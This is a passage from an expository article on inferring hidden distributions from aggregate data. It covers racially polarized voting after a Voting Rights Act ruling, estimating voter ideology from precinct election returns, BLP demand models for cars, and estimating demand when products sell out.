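The majority reasoned that federal courts have refused since 2019 to hear complaints that a map favours one party, but challengers could present such a complaint as one about race where most Black voters are Democrats and most White voters are Republicans. The website Strength In Numbers (2026) objects that party is largely a consequence of race in modern America, so controlling for party removes much of the polarization that the analysis is supposed to measure. Statisticians call this error conditioning on a mediator.

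The objection is sound as a point about measuring how differently the two groups vote, but the justices had changed the quantity to be measured. They wanted to know whether voters divide by race in ways that party doesn't explain. They gave the original *Gingles* case as an example, because Black and White voters there had voted very differently within the Democratic Party. No estimate can resolve the legal dispute over whether Section 2 should depend on that question. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that challengers would now need proof of a racial motive, which she called "nearly impossible" to provide, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

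Soon after the decision, the federal appeals court for the region withdrew its earlier ruling that Louisiana's state legislative districts violate the Act, according to Business Report's *LaPolitics*. The decision also prompted six Southern states to redraw their congressional maps, according to WashU (2026).

The new requirement also makes the statistical task harder. Controlling for party here means comparing Black and White voters of the same party, whereas the adjustment for income or distance from a city leaves those features' contribution in the final gap. An analyst therefore has to split two groups into at least four and estimate all of them from the same precinct totals. Black Republicans, for example, make up only about 0.6% of registrants in the North Carolina figures, so the Duncan-Davis bounds for them would be useless almost everywhere, and a regression would have to extrapolate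 much further than it did for Hispanic voters.

Party primaries avoid some of this, because everyone counted in a Democratic primary chose to vote in it. But the analyst then needs to know the racial make-up of those voters, which may differ from the precinct's. Primary voters may also differ from the party's other supporters.

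## Voters' ideology, estimated from vote shares

Researchers also use precinct totals to estimate where voters stand between left and right. Surveys ask people directly but rarely reach enough of them to describe a single precinct, whereas election returns cover every precinct. Nahm, Pentland and Krafft (2016) tried this in *Inferring Population Preferences via Mixtures of Spatial Voting Models*, using the 2006, 2008 and 2010 congressional elections in Texas, New York and Ohio.

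The estimates are based on the spatial model of voting, which goes back to Anthony Downs's work in the 1950s. In this model, every voter has an ideal point on a left-right scale, the two candidates have positions on the same scale, and each voter chooses the nearer candidate.

### What one election can show

Let the Democrat stand at $c_0$ and the Republican further right at $c_1$. A voter at the midpoint $m = (c_0 + c_1)/2$ is equally far from both, and everyone to the left of $m$ votes for the Democrat. If $F(m)$ is the fraction of voters whose ideal points lie to the left of $m$, the Democrat's vote share equals $F(m)$, so an election gives the value of the distribution function $F$ at one point.

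Suppose the ideal points follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A Democratic share $s$ then implies

$$\frac{m - \mu}{\sigma} = \Phi^{-1}(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal. This is one equation with two unknowns. If the Democrat wins 84% with the midpoint at 1, the right-hand side is 1, so any pair with $\mu = 1 - \sigma$ fits. The voters could have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. They could also be nearly unanimous, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

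Political scientists often use a district's presidential vote as a measure of its ideology, but vote share depends on how spread out voters are as well as on their average position. If the midpoint between the candidates is 0, a district with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 gives the Democrat 84% of the vote. A district with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 gives her only 69%, although its average voter is further left. Kernell (2009) argues in *Giving Order to Districts* that using vote shares this way produces systematically wrong estimates. She instead estimated each district's distribution of voter ideology from several elections, and her estimates outperformed vote shares.

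### Why a third election helps

If voters' ideology is normally distributed, two elections with different midpoints are enough to determine its mean and standard deviation. Shares of 50% at midpoint 0 and 84% at midpoint 1 imply a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But two equally large camps, centred at −0.9 and 0.9 and each with a standard deviation of 0.21, would produce the same two results. In the normal electorate, 38% of voters are within half a unit of zero, compared with 3% in the divided one. A third election with its midpoint at 0.5 would distinguish the two electorates.

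| Midpoint | Democratic share, one normal electorate | Democratic share, two camps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 51% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |

Each additional midpoint fills in more of the curve, but only between the leftmost and rightmost midpoints. In both electorates, 16% of voters are to the right of 1, but the three results don't show whether those voters are at 1.1 or at 50. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, election results put a lower limit on the variance of voters' positions but no upper limit.

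### Pooling precincts into clusters

In any one year a precinct votes in a single House race, and every precinct in a district has the same midpoint. Nahm and colleagues get more points on the curve by assuming that many precincts, including some in different districts, have the same distribution of ideal points. They take the candidates' positions from CFscores, which Adam Bonica estimated from campaign-finance records. Lower scores are more liberal, and the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.

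Their model describes how a state's results come about:

1. Each precinct belongs to one of $K = 4$ clusters, and $\theta_k$ is the probability of belonging to cluster $k$. A Dirichlet prior makes every possible set of four probabilities equally likely beforehand.
2. Ideal points in cluster $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The prior for $\mu_k$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The prior for $\sigma_k$ is an inverse gamma distribution with both parameters set to 1, which has a median of about 1.4 and a long upper tail.
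3. Every voter chooses the nearer candidate, so a voter in precinct $i$, if it belongs to cluster $k$, votes Democratic with probability $\Phi_{ik} = \Phi\big((m_i - \mu_k)/\sigma_k\big)$.

Nobody has to estimate individual ideal points. Since voters are independent draws from their cluster's distribution, the number of Democratic votes follows a binomial distribution. Summing over the clusters a precinct might belong to gives the posterior for the remaining unknowns:

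$$p(\theta, \mu, \sigma \mid \text{votes}) \propto p(\theta)\,p(\mu, \sigma) \prod_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, \Phi_{ik}^{\,n_{0i}} (1 - \Phi_{ik})^{n_{1i}},$$

where $n_{0i}$ and $n_{1i}$ are the two candidates' votes in precinct $i$. The paper's own formula has half the difference between the candidates' positions, $(c_1 - c_0)/2$, in place of the midpoint. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's description of its predictions uses the midpoint, and only the midpoint follows from the voting rule. For candidates at −1 and 1, the midpoint is 0 but half the difference is 1.

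The posterior has no simple closed form, so the researchers explored it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. In its basic form, the algorithm proposes a small random change to the parameters and accepts it if the posterior rises. If the posterior falls, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Over many steps, it visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. For each state and year, the researchers ran the algorithm from four random starting points, kept the set of parameters with the highest posterior, and assigned each precinct to its most probable cluster. These choices discard the information about uncertainty that the algorithm provides.

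### Checks against surveys and other elections

To compare their results with surveys, Nahm and colleagues averaged the estimated precinct means within each congressional district and put them on a logarithmic scale. These averages had a correlation of 0.31 with residents' self-descriptions, from very liberal to very conservative, in a large national survey. The correlation was 0.25 with residents' self-placement on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.41 with district estimates that Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw made by combining a decade of surveys. Answers to the two survey questions correlated more strongly with those district estimates, at 0.65 and 0.72.

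The model's estimates are therefore positively correlated with self-descriptions, but a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in them. The paper doesn't report such correlations for the raw vote shares, so it's hard to tell how much the model improves on them.

The researchers also varied the number of clusters, rerunning Texas and New York with two and eight. They reran all three states with uniform and Laplace distributions in place of the normal. Correlations with the district estimates in these versions ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 in the main version, though the versions with two and eight clusters leave out Ohio.

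They also used the estimated distributions to predict the Democratic share in the next House election and in a Senate election held the same year. Their prediction for each precinct was the fraction of voters to the left of the midpoint between the new candidates. They compared these predictions with three alternatives: the party's share in the earlier election, the party affiliations people reported in surveys, and a method based on the Tausanovitch-Warshaw estimates. Their model tended to do at least as well in all but one case. This is some evidence that the distributions are accurate in the middle, where the midpoints fall, but little evidence about the tails, because distributions that agree near the midpoints make the same predictions.

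### Are voters more extreme than candidates?

Taken at face value, Nahm and colleagues' results show that voters were more spread out than candidates but less divided into two camps. The table gives the standard deviation, their measure of spread, for the candidates and for five versions of the voter model.

| State and year | Candidates | Voters, main version | Two clusters | Eight clusters | Uniform | Laplace |
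|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 2006 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 110.6 | 2.1 | 19.3 |
| Texas 2008 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 38.6 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| Texas 2010 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 193.2 |
| New York 2006 | 0.8 | 39.5 | 7.8 | 60.5 | 27.5 | 61.6 |
| New York 2008 | 0.8 | 78.5 | 189.0 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| New York 2010 | 0.8 | 39.3 | 4.6 | 55.8 | 21.5 | 53.6 |

Voters were more spread out than candidates in every version, including those for Ohio, but the estimated spreads are not believable. The same 2010 Texas votes give a standard deviation of 2 or 193, depending on settings that the votes don't determine. In Ohio, the main version's estimated standard deviation falls from 74 in 2008 to under 3 in 2010, and the state's voters can't have changed that much in two years. The paper calls the 2008 Ohio estimate implausibly wide.

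The researchers say this happens because the tails of the distributions are nearly non-identifiable, so the posterior puts a lot of weight on very wide distributions. The priors also contribute. Suppose the only evidence about a cluster is a 60% Democratic share of a large number of votes at midpoint 0. Under the paper's priors, this result raises the probability that the cluster's standard deviation exceeds 10 from about 10% to about 43%. This is because a wide distribution can produce a share near 60% with many different means, while a narrow one can do so only with means in a very small range. The researchers found that a more informative prior on the variance helped somewhat.

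The evidence that voters are less divided into two camps is weaker still. One measure is the distance between the centres of two equally large normal groups fitted to a distribution, divided by their standard deviation. The candidates' score shouldn't depend on the voter model, yet for Texas in 2010 it is 0.13 in the main results and 2.17 in the results with eight clusters. The other measure is kurtosis, which tends to be low when a distribution has two separate peaks. The paper's negative figures imply that it subtracts 3 from the kurtosis, as is usual, so no distribution can score below −2. But with uniform components, the paper reports −3.00 for Ohio's voters in 2010. Its printed formula omits a term that depends only on how far each cluster's mean is from the overall mean, which may explain the impossible value.

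The method assumes that the distribution of voters' ideology in each precinct has one peak. When the researchers simulated precincts whose voters formed two camps, it still recovered two peaks at the district and state levels. But the simulated voters all followed the spatial voting rule, so this test doesn't show how the method handles real voters who don't.

### Precincts with similar results

Nahm and colleagues justify the clusters on the grounds that neighbouring precincts probably have similar voters. But the model assigns clusters using only the votes and the candidates' positions, not location, income or any other description of a precinct. If two precincts in the same district each split 50–50 with the midpoint at 0, they get the same estimated distribution, even if one is full of moderates and the other is divided between the far left and the far right.

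Pooling across districts can also exaggerate how much voters' ideology varies within a precinct. Suppose that voters in one precinct have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and split 50–50 at midpoint 0. Voters in a precinct in another district have a mean of 0.7 and the same standard deviation, and the Democrat wins 84% there at midpoint 1. If the model puts both precincts in one cluster, the two results fit a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is more than three times the true standard deviation in either precinct, because the model counts the difference between the precincts as variation among the voters within each.

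The error arises because the more conservative precinct also had more conservative candidates, which is plausible because candidates often adapt to their districts. The method requires voters' positions to be unrelated to the midpoint within a cluster, much as Goodman's regression requires a group's support to be unrelated to its share of the precinct.

Four clusters also allow only four expected vote shares among all the precincts of a district. Under the binomial formula, the vote share in a precinct of 1,000 voters typically deviates from its expected value by only about 1.6 percentage points. Real precincts vary much more continuously, so many will fall far outside what any cluster predicts. A hierarchical model that let each precinct differ somewhat from its cluster would describe them better, but it would need even more information to separate differences between precincts from differences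 among voters.

### Party loyalty and turnout

Many people vote for the same party whoever its candidate is. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest interpreting their estimates as "expressed preferences". But party loyalty can distort the estimated spread. Suppose that 45% of voters always vote Democratic, 45% always vote Republican, and the remaining 10% choose the nearer candidate. If the ideal points of this 10% are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the Democrat gets 50% of the vote when the midpoint between the candidates is 0 and 53.4% when it is 1. A single normal distribution fitted to those two vote shares would have a standard deviation of almost 12. Party loyalty could account for some of the very large estimates, even if the loyal voters are all moderates.

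Abstention can have the opposite effect. Suppose voters' ideology is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anyone within half a unit of the midpoint abstains because they see too little difference between the candidates. The Democrat still gets 50% at midpoint 0, but now gets 91% of the votes cast at midpoint 1. A model that ignores abstention would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.74.

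People who stay at home may also lean to one side. Berry, Cox and Haile (2026) studied House elections from 2016 to 2020 using precinct results and turnout records for all registered voters. They estimated a model in which people weigh the burden of voting, and found that those who perceive it as high tend to favour Democrats. If the same was true in 2006–2010, the distribution of ideal points among people who voted would be further right than among everyone eligible to vote. Precinct results alone can't correct for this because they contain no votes from people who stayed at home.

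### Asking people to compare options

A researcher who can choose the questions avoids some of these problems. Tatli and colleagues also assume that people choose the nearest option in each single comparison, but they put each question to a random sample of the same population. Because the samples are random, people who answer different questions are alike on average, which Nahm and colleagues had to assume about precincts.

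On a single scale, the answers identify the fraction of people between each pair of neighbouring midpoints, as in the earlier example about sugar in coffee. Like the three elections above, they don't show how people are spread within an interval or how far out those at the two ends are.

With two dimensions, such as economic and social policy, each comparison divides the plane with a line. Three lines can create seven regions, but the three answers give only four independent equations for the fraction of people in each region, even counting the requirement that the fractions add up to one. Even if everyone's ideal point lies in just two of the regions, the answers may not show which two. They can still limit what the fractions could be. If 80% of people prefer the left-wing option on economic policy and 70% prefer it on social policy, then between 50% and 70% prefer it on both, by the same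 reasoning as for the Duncan-Davis bounds.

To get a single estimate, Tatli and colleagues favour solutions in which neighbouring regions contain similar fractions of the population, which is another form of pooling. Having more people answer reduces only part of the resulting error. The rest depends on how far the true distribution is from one in which each region's share of the population is proportional to its size.

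They were able to check this approach against real preferences, whereas Nahm and colleagues could not check the shape of their precinct distributions. In one test, about pictures of shoes, they estimated the true distribution from participants who answered every possible pair, then checked how well the method recovered it from single answers by the others. An equivalent test for elections would survey a few precincts in depth, as Nahm and colleagues suggest.

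A one-dimensional model can still be useful when voters care about several issues. Tatli and colleagues note that if all the dividing lines are parallel, the problem reduces to one dimension and becomes identifiable again. Elections come close to this if Democrats and Republicans differ in roughly the same way everywhere. The results then describe where voters stand along the line between the parties, but not how they differ in directions perpendicular to it.

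The failure in two dimensions concerns a fixed list of comparisons. If we knew what fraction of people lie on each side of every possible line, a theorem by Cramér and Wold implies that we could determine the whole distribution. Merlo and de Paula (2017), in *Identification and Estimation of Preference Distributions When Voters Are Ideological*, proved that under suitable conditions aggregate election returns can also identify the distribution of voters' preferences, without assuming it has a particular shape such as the normal. They applied their method to the 1999 European Parliament elections.

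The position of the dividing lines also matters. In Ge and colleagues' model, one ordinary comparison per voter doesn't reveal the spread of tastes, because every line passes through the centre of the space and the answers don't show how strong a preference is. Asking whether a voter strongly prefers one option moves the line away from the centre, and one answer per voter is then enough to identify the full distribution.

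## Consumers' tastes, estimated from sales totals and sold-out products

Sales figures are aggregate feedback, like election returns, and they understate demand for a product that sells out. Economists use them to predict what a product's buyers would do if its price rose or it were no longer sold. A competition authority needs such predictions to decide whether two carmakers may merge.

### What a single taste predicts

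The multinomial logit extends the Bradley-Terry model to menus of more than two options. Every shopper has the same scores apart from the random part, and picks product $j$ from the available set $S$ with probability

$$P(j \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{u_k}}.$$

In the logit model, the ratio between two products' probabilities of being chosen doesn't depend on which other products are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Suppose two vans, A and B, and a sports car, C, each hold a third of sales, and the manufacturer withdraws A. B and C sold equally before, so the logit predicts they will sell equally afterwards, with half of A's buyers going to each.

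Suppose that two thirds of buyers want only a van and don't mind which, while the rest want only C. All of A's buyers then go to B, which ends up with two thirds of the market instead of half. An authority that relied on the logit would underestimate how much competition a merger of A and B would remove.

The logit has the same flaw when prices change. If A's price rises by 1%, the model predicts that B's sales rise by $\alpha p_A s_A$ percent, where $\alpha$ is shoppers' sensitivity to price, $p_A$ is A's price and $s_A$ is its share. This expression doesn't depend on B, so the predicted percentage rise is the same for the sports car as for the other van.

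### Letting tastes vary

Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, developed a model that avoids this and can still be fitted to product-level totals. They applied it to the US car industry, and economists now call the model BLP after their initials. Consumer $i$'s utility from product $j$ in market $t$, usually a city or a year, is

$$u_{ijt} = \beta_i x_{jt} - \alpha_i p_{jt} + \xi_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

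Here $x_{jt}$ is a feature such as size, and $p_{jt}$ is the price. The random coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\alpha_i$ differ between consumers, usually following normal distributions whose means and standard deviations the economist wants to know. The term $\xi_{jt}$ is appeal that buyers and firms can see but the economist can't, such as a brand's prestige, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the usual Gumbel noise. Consumers can also choose the outside option of buying nothing, which has a utility of zero plus noise. A product's share is the logit probability averaged over all consumers:

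$$s_{jt} = \int \frac{\exp(\beta_i x_{jt} - \alpha_i p_{jt} + \xi_{jt})}{1 + \sum_k \exp(\beta_i x_{kt} - \alpha_i p_{kt} + \xi_{kt})}\, f(\beta_i, \alpha_i)\, d\beta_i\, d\alpha_i.$$

The population's choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), even though each consumer's choices satisfy it. Most people who bought van A like vans, so most of them would have chosen van B if van A had been sold out.

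To estimate the model, the economist first works backwards from shares to utilities. The part of a product's utility that is the same for everyone is its mean utility, $\delta_{jt} = \beta x_{jt} - \alpha p_{jt} + \xi_{jt}$, where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the average coefficients. For any assumed spread of tastes, exactly one set of mean utilities reproduces the observed shares. A simple iteration finds it:

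$$\delta_{jt} \leftarrow \delta_{jt} + \ln s_{jt} - \ln \hat{s}_{jt}(\delta_t),$$

where $\hat{s}_{jt}$ is the share that the model predicts. If the predicted share is too high, the step lowers the product's mean utility.

If 20% of a café's customers buy its only dessert and they all have the same taste, the dessert's mean utility is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. If instead half the customers like it two units more than average and half two units less, the model predicts a share of 34% at −1.39, so the first step lowers the mean utility to −1.92. The next two steps give −2.22 and −2.36, and the iteration settles at −2.45, where the predicted share is 20%.

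### Why one market is not enough

Both descriptions of the café's customers fit its sales perfectly, as would any other spread of tastes, because the model has $J$ mean utilities to fit the $J$ products' shares. One market's shares therefore carry no information about the spread. Estimating it requires prices to change or products to come and go.

Suppose the café cuts the dessert's price and the share rises to 40%. That could mean customers all have the same taste and the cut was worth one unit of utility, or that their tastes are split and the cut was worth 1.58 units. A second cut of the same size distinguishes the two.

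| Price | Same taste for everyone | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 20% | 20% |
| After one cut | 40% | 40% |
| After two cuts | 65% | 58% |

In the split population, three quarters of the dessert's fans are already buying it after the first price cut, so fewer are left for the second cut to attract. A third price helps us infer consumers' tastes, just as a third election helped us infer voters' ideal points.

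Changes in the menu are informative for a similar reason. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of sales in one city, and in another city, which doesn't sell A, B outsells C by two to one. Separate groups of van and sports-car buyers would produce this pattern. But a single-taste logit can also reproduce it if van B has more unobserved appeal in the second city, by $\ln 2 = 0.69$ units. If $\xi_{jt}$ can take any value in every market, adding cities never distinguishes the two explanations, because each new share adds a new unknown.

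The economist therefore has to restrict $\xi_{jt}$, for example by assuming that A's absence from a city is unrelated to B's unobserved appeal there. Then, if B outsells C by two to one in every city without A, varied tastes explain the pattern much better than coincidence does.

This reasoning assumes that tastes have the same distribution in each city. Suppose that only half the buyers in the second city want vans, which may be why nobody sells A there. B and C then split its sales equally, exactly as the single-taste logit predicts, and an economist who pooled the two cities would conclude that van A and the sports car were equally good substitutes for van B. If family sizes or incomes in each city are known, the economist can let the coefficients depend on them, but this helps only to the extent that they account for the difference in tastes.

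### Instruments for price

Price changes are an unreliable guide to how much buyers care about price, because firms set prices knowing how appealing their products are. Suppose a carmaker raises a model's price in the year it becomes fashionable, and the added appeal exactly offsets the higher price. The model's market share stays the same, so simply comparing the two years would wrongly suggest that buyers don't care about price.

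The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable $z_{jt}$ that affects prices or the competition a product faces but is unrelated to its unobserved appeal. An exchange rate can serve for imported cars, because it changes the cost of bringing them in but not how much people like them. Another common choice is the features of competing products, which affect both the price a firm can charge and how many close substitutes its buyers have. Formally, the assumption is

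$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_{jt} \mid z_{jt}] = 0.$$

The economist guesses a spread of tastes, inverts the shares to get the mean utilities, subtracts the part due to features and price, and checks whether the remainder $\xi_{jt}$ is correlated with the instruments. The estimate is the set of parameters that brings these correlations closest to zero. Each new guess requires a new inversion in every market, which is especially slow when few people choose the outside option. *Nested Pseudo-GMM Estimation of Demand for Differentiated Products* (Aguirregabiria, Liu and Luo, 2026) reorders the computation to avoid the repeated inversions. With a moderate number of products, its algorithm is about twice as fast as the previous fastest, but it needs the same assumptions about instruments.

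Those assumptions matter a great deal in practice. In *Estimating Discrete Choice Demand Models with Sparse Market–Product Shocks*, Lu and Shimizu (2026) fitted a simple BLP model to an updated dataset on the US car market, changing only the instruments between fits. The own-price elasticity in the table is the percentage change in a car's sales when its price rises by 1%, averaged over cars.

| Instruments | Own-price elasticity | Standard deviation of the price coefficient |
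|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | −4.35 | 0 |
| Features of the firm's other cars and of rivals' cars | −4.40 | 0 |
| Last year's price | −1.29 | 0.21 |
| Last year's features | −2.48 | 0 |
| Last year's price, using year-to-year changes | −1.65 | 0.39 |
| Last year's features, using year-to-year changes | −0.77 | 0 |

A firm that sells one product and maximizes profit charges a markup equal to the price divided by the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of −4.40 implies a markup of 23% of the price, and −1.29 implies 78%. At −0.77 the markup would be 130% of the price, which would require the car's production cost to be negative. In four of the six versions the estimated spread in price sensitivity is zero, which reduces the model to a plain logit. Lu and Shimizu say the pattern fits earlier concerns about weak instruments, which are too loosely related to prices and substitution to determine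 the estimates. The model has only one random coefficient, so a richer model might give more stable results.

Even with ideal instruments, the standard method can have a second solution. The assumption is that $\xi_{jt}$ averages zero at every value of the instrument, but the method uses only a few overall averages. Jin and Xie (2026), in *Conditional-Moment Estimation and Inference in the BLP Model*, construct a market with two products in which the full assumption identifies the spread, but a wrong value also satisfies the standard method's conditions, even with the statistically optimal instrument. One of the three "prices" in their example is −4, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. They recommend estimating from the full assumption directly.

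Lu and Shimizu estimate tastes without instruments. They write a product's unobserved appeal as $\xi_{jt} = \bar\xi_t + \eta_{jt}$, a part shared by every product in the market plus a deviation, and assume that most deviations are zero. In a supermarket, for instance, only a few yogurts may have a special display in a given week. They show that if fewer than half the products in a market deviate, and further technical conditions hold, both the tastes and the deviations are identified. They estimate the model with a horseshoe prior, a form of partial pooling across products that pulls small deviations strongly towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

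When promotions were left out of the model for the yogurt data, the estimated deviations picked them up. This is better evidence for the sparsity assumption than the sparsity of the estimates, since the prior favours sparse estimates anyway. The assumption is harder to believe for cars, because nearly every car model has some prestige or styling that the data don't measure.

Another solution is to ask buyers for more information. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2003), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, added data on each buyer's second-choice car and obtained good estimates of substitution patterns. When a van buyer names another van as her second choice, this is direct evidence of how she would substitute. Sales totals provide such evidence only when prices or the available products change.

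### The people who buy nothing

To turn sales into shares, an economist also needs to know how many people could have bought something, which sales data don't include. Predictions can depend heavily on this number. Suppose A sells 100 units and B sells 50. If the market has 200 people, 50 of them bought nothing, and a plain logit predicts that half of A's buyers would switch to B if A disappeared. If the market has 1,000 people, 850 bought nothing, and the prediction falls to under 6%.

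*Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 29 articles in leading economics journals that used BLP. Of these, 24 relied on ad hoc assumptions about market size or the outside option, and only five checked how much their results depended on such assumptions. With the paper's method, the researcher instead states a range for the outside share and calculates every set of parameters consistent with it. Tastes can then usually be identified only up to a range, but in the paper's numerical example, the ranges were narrow enough to be useful when uncertainty about the outside share was small.

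### Demand hidden by an empty shelf

Shares also mislead when some customers could not buy a product. Suppose 100 customers visit a shop that sells A and B. Of the first 60 customers, 30 buy A, 18 buy B and 12 buy nothing. A then sells out. Of the remaining 40 customers, 24 buy B and 16 buy nothing.

| | First 60 customers | Next 40 customers | Total recorded | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
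| A | 30 | sold out | 30 | 50 |
| B | 18 | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Nothing | 12 | 16 | 28 | 20 |

B outsold A by 42 to 30, but half of the customers who could choose freely took A. If the later customers had the same tastes as the earlier ones, A was the first choice of 50 of the 100. A manager who ordered stock according to sales would order more of B and run out of A even sooner.

Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff published an EM algorithm for this problem in 2012. As Remenyi and Luo (2020) explain in *Demand Estimation from Sales Transaction Data*, it treats sales as an incomplete record of customers' first choices. In the shop, the hidden data are the first choices of the 40 customers who found A sold out. Under the logit, each of them wanted A first with the same probability $a$, whether she went on to buy B or left. The expectation step therefore counts $40a$ of them as wanting A, and the maximization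 step updates the estimate to

$$a \leftarrow \frac{30 + 40a}{100}.$$

The estimate starts at the recorded 30%, rises to 42%, 46.8% and 48.7%, and converges to 50%. Each round removes 60% of the remaining error because 60% of customers revealed their first choice. Of the 24 people who bought B after the stock-out, 12 turn out to have wanted B and 12 to have wanted A. In this small example, the first 60 customers' choices give the same answer without iteration. EM becomes useful when many products sell out at different times, so that few customers see the full range.

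The estimate of 50 assumes that early and late customers are equally likely to prefer A. If people who love A know that it runs out and come early, later customers want it less, but the sales data don't show this because A has already sold out. Without an assumption about the later customers' tastes, the number of customers whose first choice was A could be anywhere from 30 to 70.

A subtler bias arises from when A sells out. The last of the first 60 customers must have bought A, because the period ended when the last unit sold. Liu, Rusmevichientong and Wang showed in 2026 that such purchases bias logit estimates even when the shop records every choice and every stock-out, and that dropping them removes the bias. Here, dropping the last purchase lowers A's share from 30 out of 60 to 29 out of 59, or 49%. If the shop had stocked only two units and the third customer had bought the last one,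 the share would fall from 67% to 50%.

### When nobody counts the customers who leave

Most tills record purchases but not people who walk out. If the shop knows only that it sold 30 A and 18 B before the stock-out and 24 B after it, the logit still implies that A is chosen over B by five to three. It doesn't determine how many customers arrived. Let $s$ be the fraction of all customers who would buy something if both products were available. The same sales fit every value of $s$ equally well, and the estimated number who wanted A first is

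$$70 - 25s.$$

The answer is 50 with $s = 0.8$, as in the original example, and 57.5 with $s = 0.5$. Remenyi and Luo point out that the likelihood in the 2012 model has a continuum of maximizers for this reason, so the analyst has to get $s$ from another source, such as an airline's market share.

In this formula, $s$ also determines how willing people are to substitute. Under IIA, customers who find A gone split between B and leaving in the same proportions as customers who never wanted A. If many people leave even when nothing is sold out, the model implies that most disappointed A customers leave too. Most of the 24 later sales would then be to people who wanted B all along, which implies that many customers came and many sales of A were lost. The number of people who wanted A ranges from 45 if everyone substitutes to 70 if nobody does.

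An analyst who doesn't know $s$ can assume that customers arrive at a steady rate. If A sold out 60% of the way through the day, the later period should have had two thirds as many visitors as the earlier one, which is true only if $s = 0.8$. The assumption fails if the shop is busier at noon.

### When the time of the stock-out is unknown

A vending machine's operator may not learn that a product has run out until the next refill. Even if only one product has run out, the operator doesn't know how many customers saw the full range and how many saw the reduced one (Shao and Kleywegt, 2020, *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate*).

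In the example, the operator would know that 30 A (the whole stock) and 42 B had sold, and perhaps from a sensor that 28 people had left. These totals fit a day on which the last customer bought the last A. They also fit a day on which the first 30 customers all bought A and the other 70 either bought B or left. The likelihood of the totals keeps rising as A's assumed popularity grows, so a single such day gives no best estimate.

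Observing more days helps only if A does not sell out every day. If half of 100 daily customers want A and the machine holds 30, some A will be left about once in 60,000 days. Under the logit, a day on which A sells out gives only a lower limit on its popularity, because the other 70 customers split between B and leaving with the same probabilities no matter when A ran out. A's popularity is statistically identifiable, but the operator would learn much more by stocking 60 units of A for a week.

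With several products, EM becomes difficult because the expectation step has to average over all the orders in which customers could have made their purchases. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, give an example with three products and eight customers in which 1,680 sequences produce the same totals. Earlier researchers carried out the exact EM calculation for at most two or three stock-outs per period. Shao and Kleywegt found an error in one such calculation, by Conlon and Mortimer in 2013. It treated the products' sales before a stock-out as independent given their total, which is impossible because the sales must add up to that total.

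Wang and colleagues avoid the enumeration by imagining that each product has its own clock, which ticks at random at a rate $\theta_j = e^{u_j}$, and that leaving has a clock with rate 1. Each customer takes whichever available option ticks next. When a product sells out, its later ticks no longer count and the other clocks carry on unchanged, which is exactly what IIA requires. At any fixed clock time $\tau$ the clocks are independent, so the probability of the day's totals is a simple product, and the likelihood averages it over $\tau$:

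$$L \propto \Big(1 + \sum_{j \in C}\theta_j\Big) \int_0^\infty \pi_m(\tau) \prod_{j \in C} \pi_{x_j}(\theta_j \tau) \prod_{j \in B} \bar F_{y_j}(\theta_j \tau)\, d\tau.$$

Here $C$ is the set of products still in stock and $B$ the set that sold out. The factor $\pi_{x_j}$ is the Poisson probability of exactly $x_j$ ticks for a product that sold $x_j$ units, and $\pi_m$ is the same for the $m$ people who left. For a sold-out product with initial stock $y_j$, $\bar F_{y_j}$ is the probability of at least $y_j$ ticks. Using "at least" instead of "exactly" is the only correction for censoring. The integral is quick to compute however many products sold out, and the method handled 2,000 products over 2,000 periods in under ten minutes.

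They tested its accuracy on simulated sales of ten products to 50 customers per period, with the number of customers known. The table shows the typical error in a product's estimated weight $\theta_j$, as a percentage of the true weight.

| Periods of data | Products selling out per period | Ignoring stock-outs | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 25% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
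| 200 | 50% | 28.3% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 50% | 27.7% | 3.5% |

More data hardly reduced the error of the method that ignored stock-outs, because its error is a bias.

When the number of customers was unknown, the exact method did much worse. With 200 periods and a quarter of products selling out, its typical error was 39%, compared with 15% for a method that ignored stock-outs but was given the true average number of customers. With half the products selling out, the exact method's error fell to 19% and the other method's rose to 31%. Stock-outs help the exact method because the resulting increase in other products' sales shows how many customers leave without buying. Wang and colleagues prove that with at least two products, these totals identify both the average number of customers and the products' weights, provided customers arrive at the same average rate in every period. But that inference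 relies on IIA, which the simulated customers were built to follow.

### When customers don't substitute as the logit assumes

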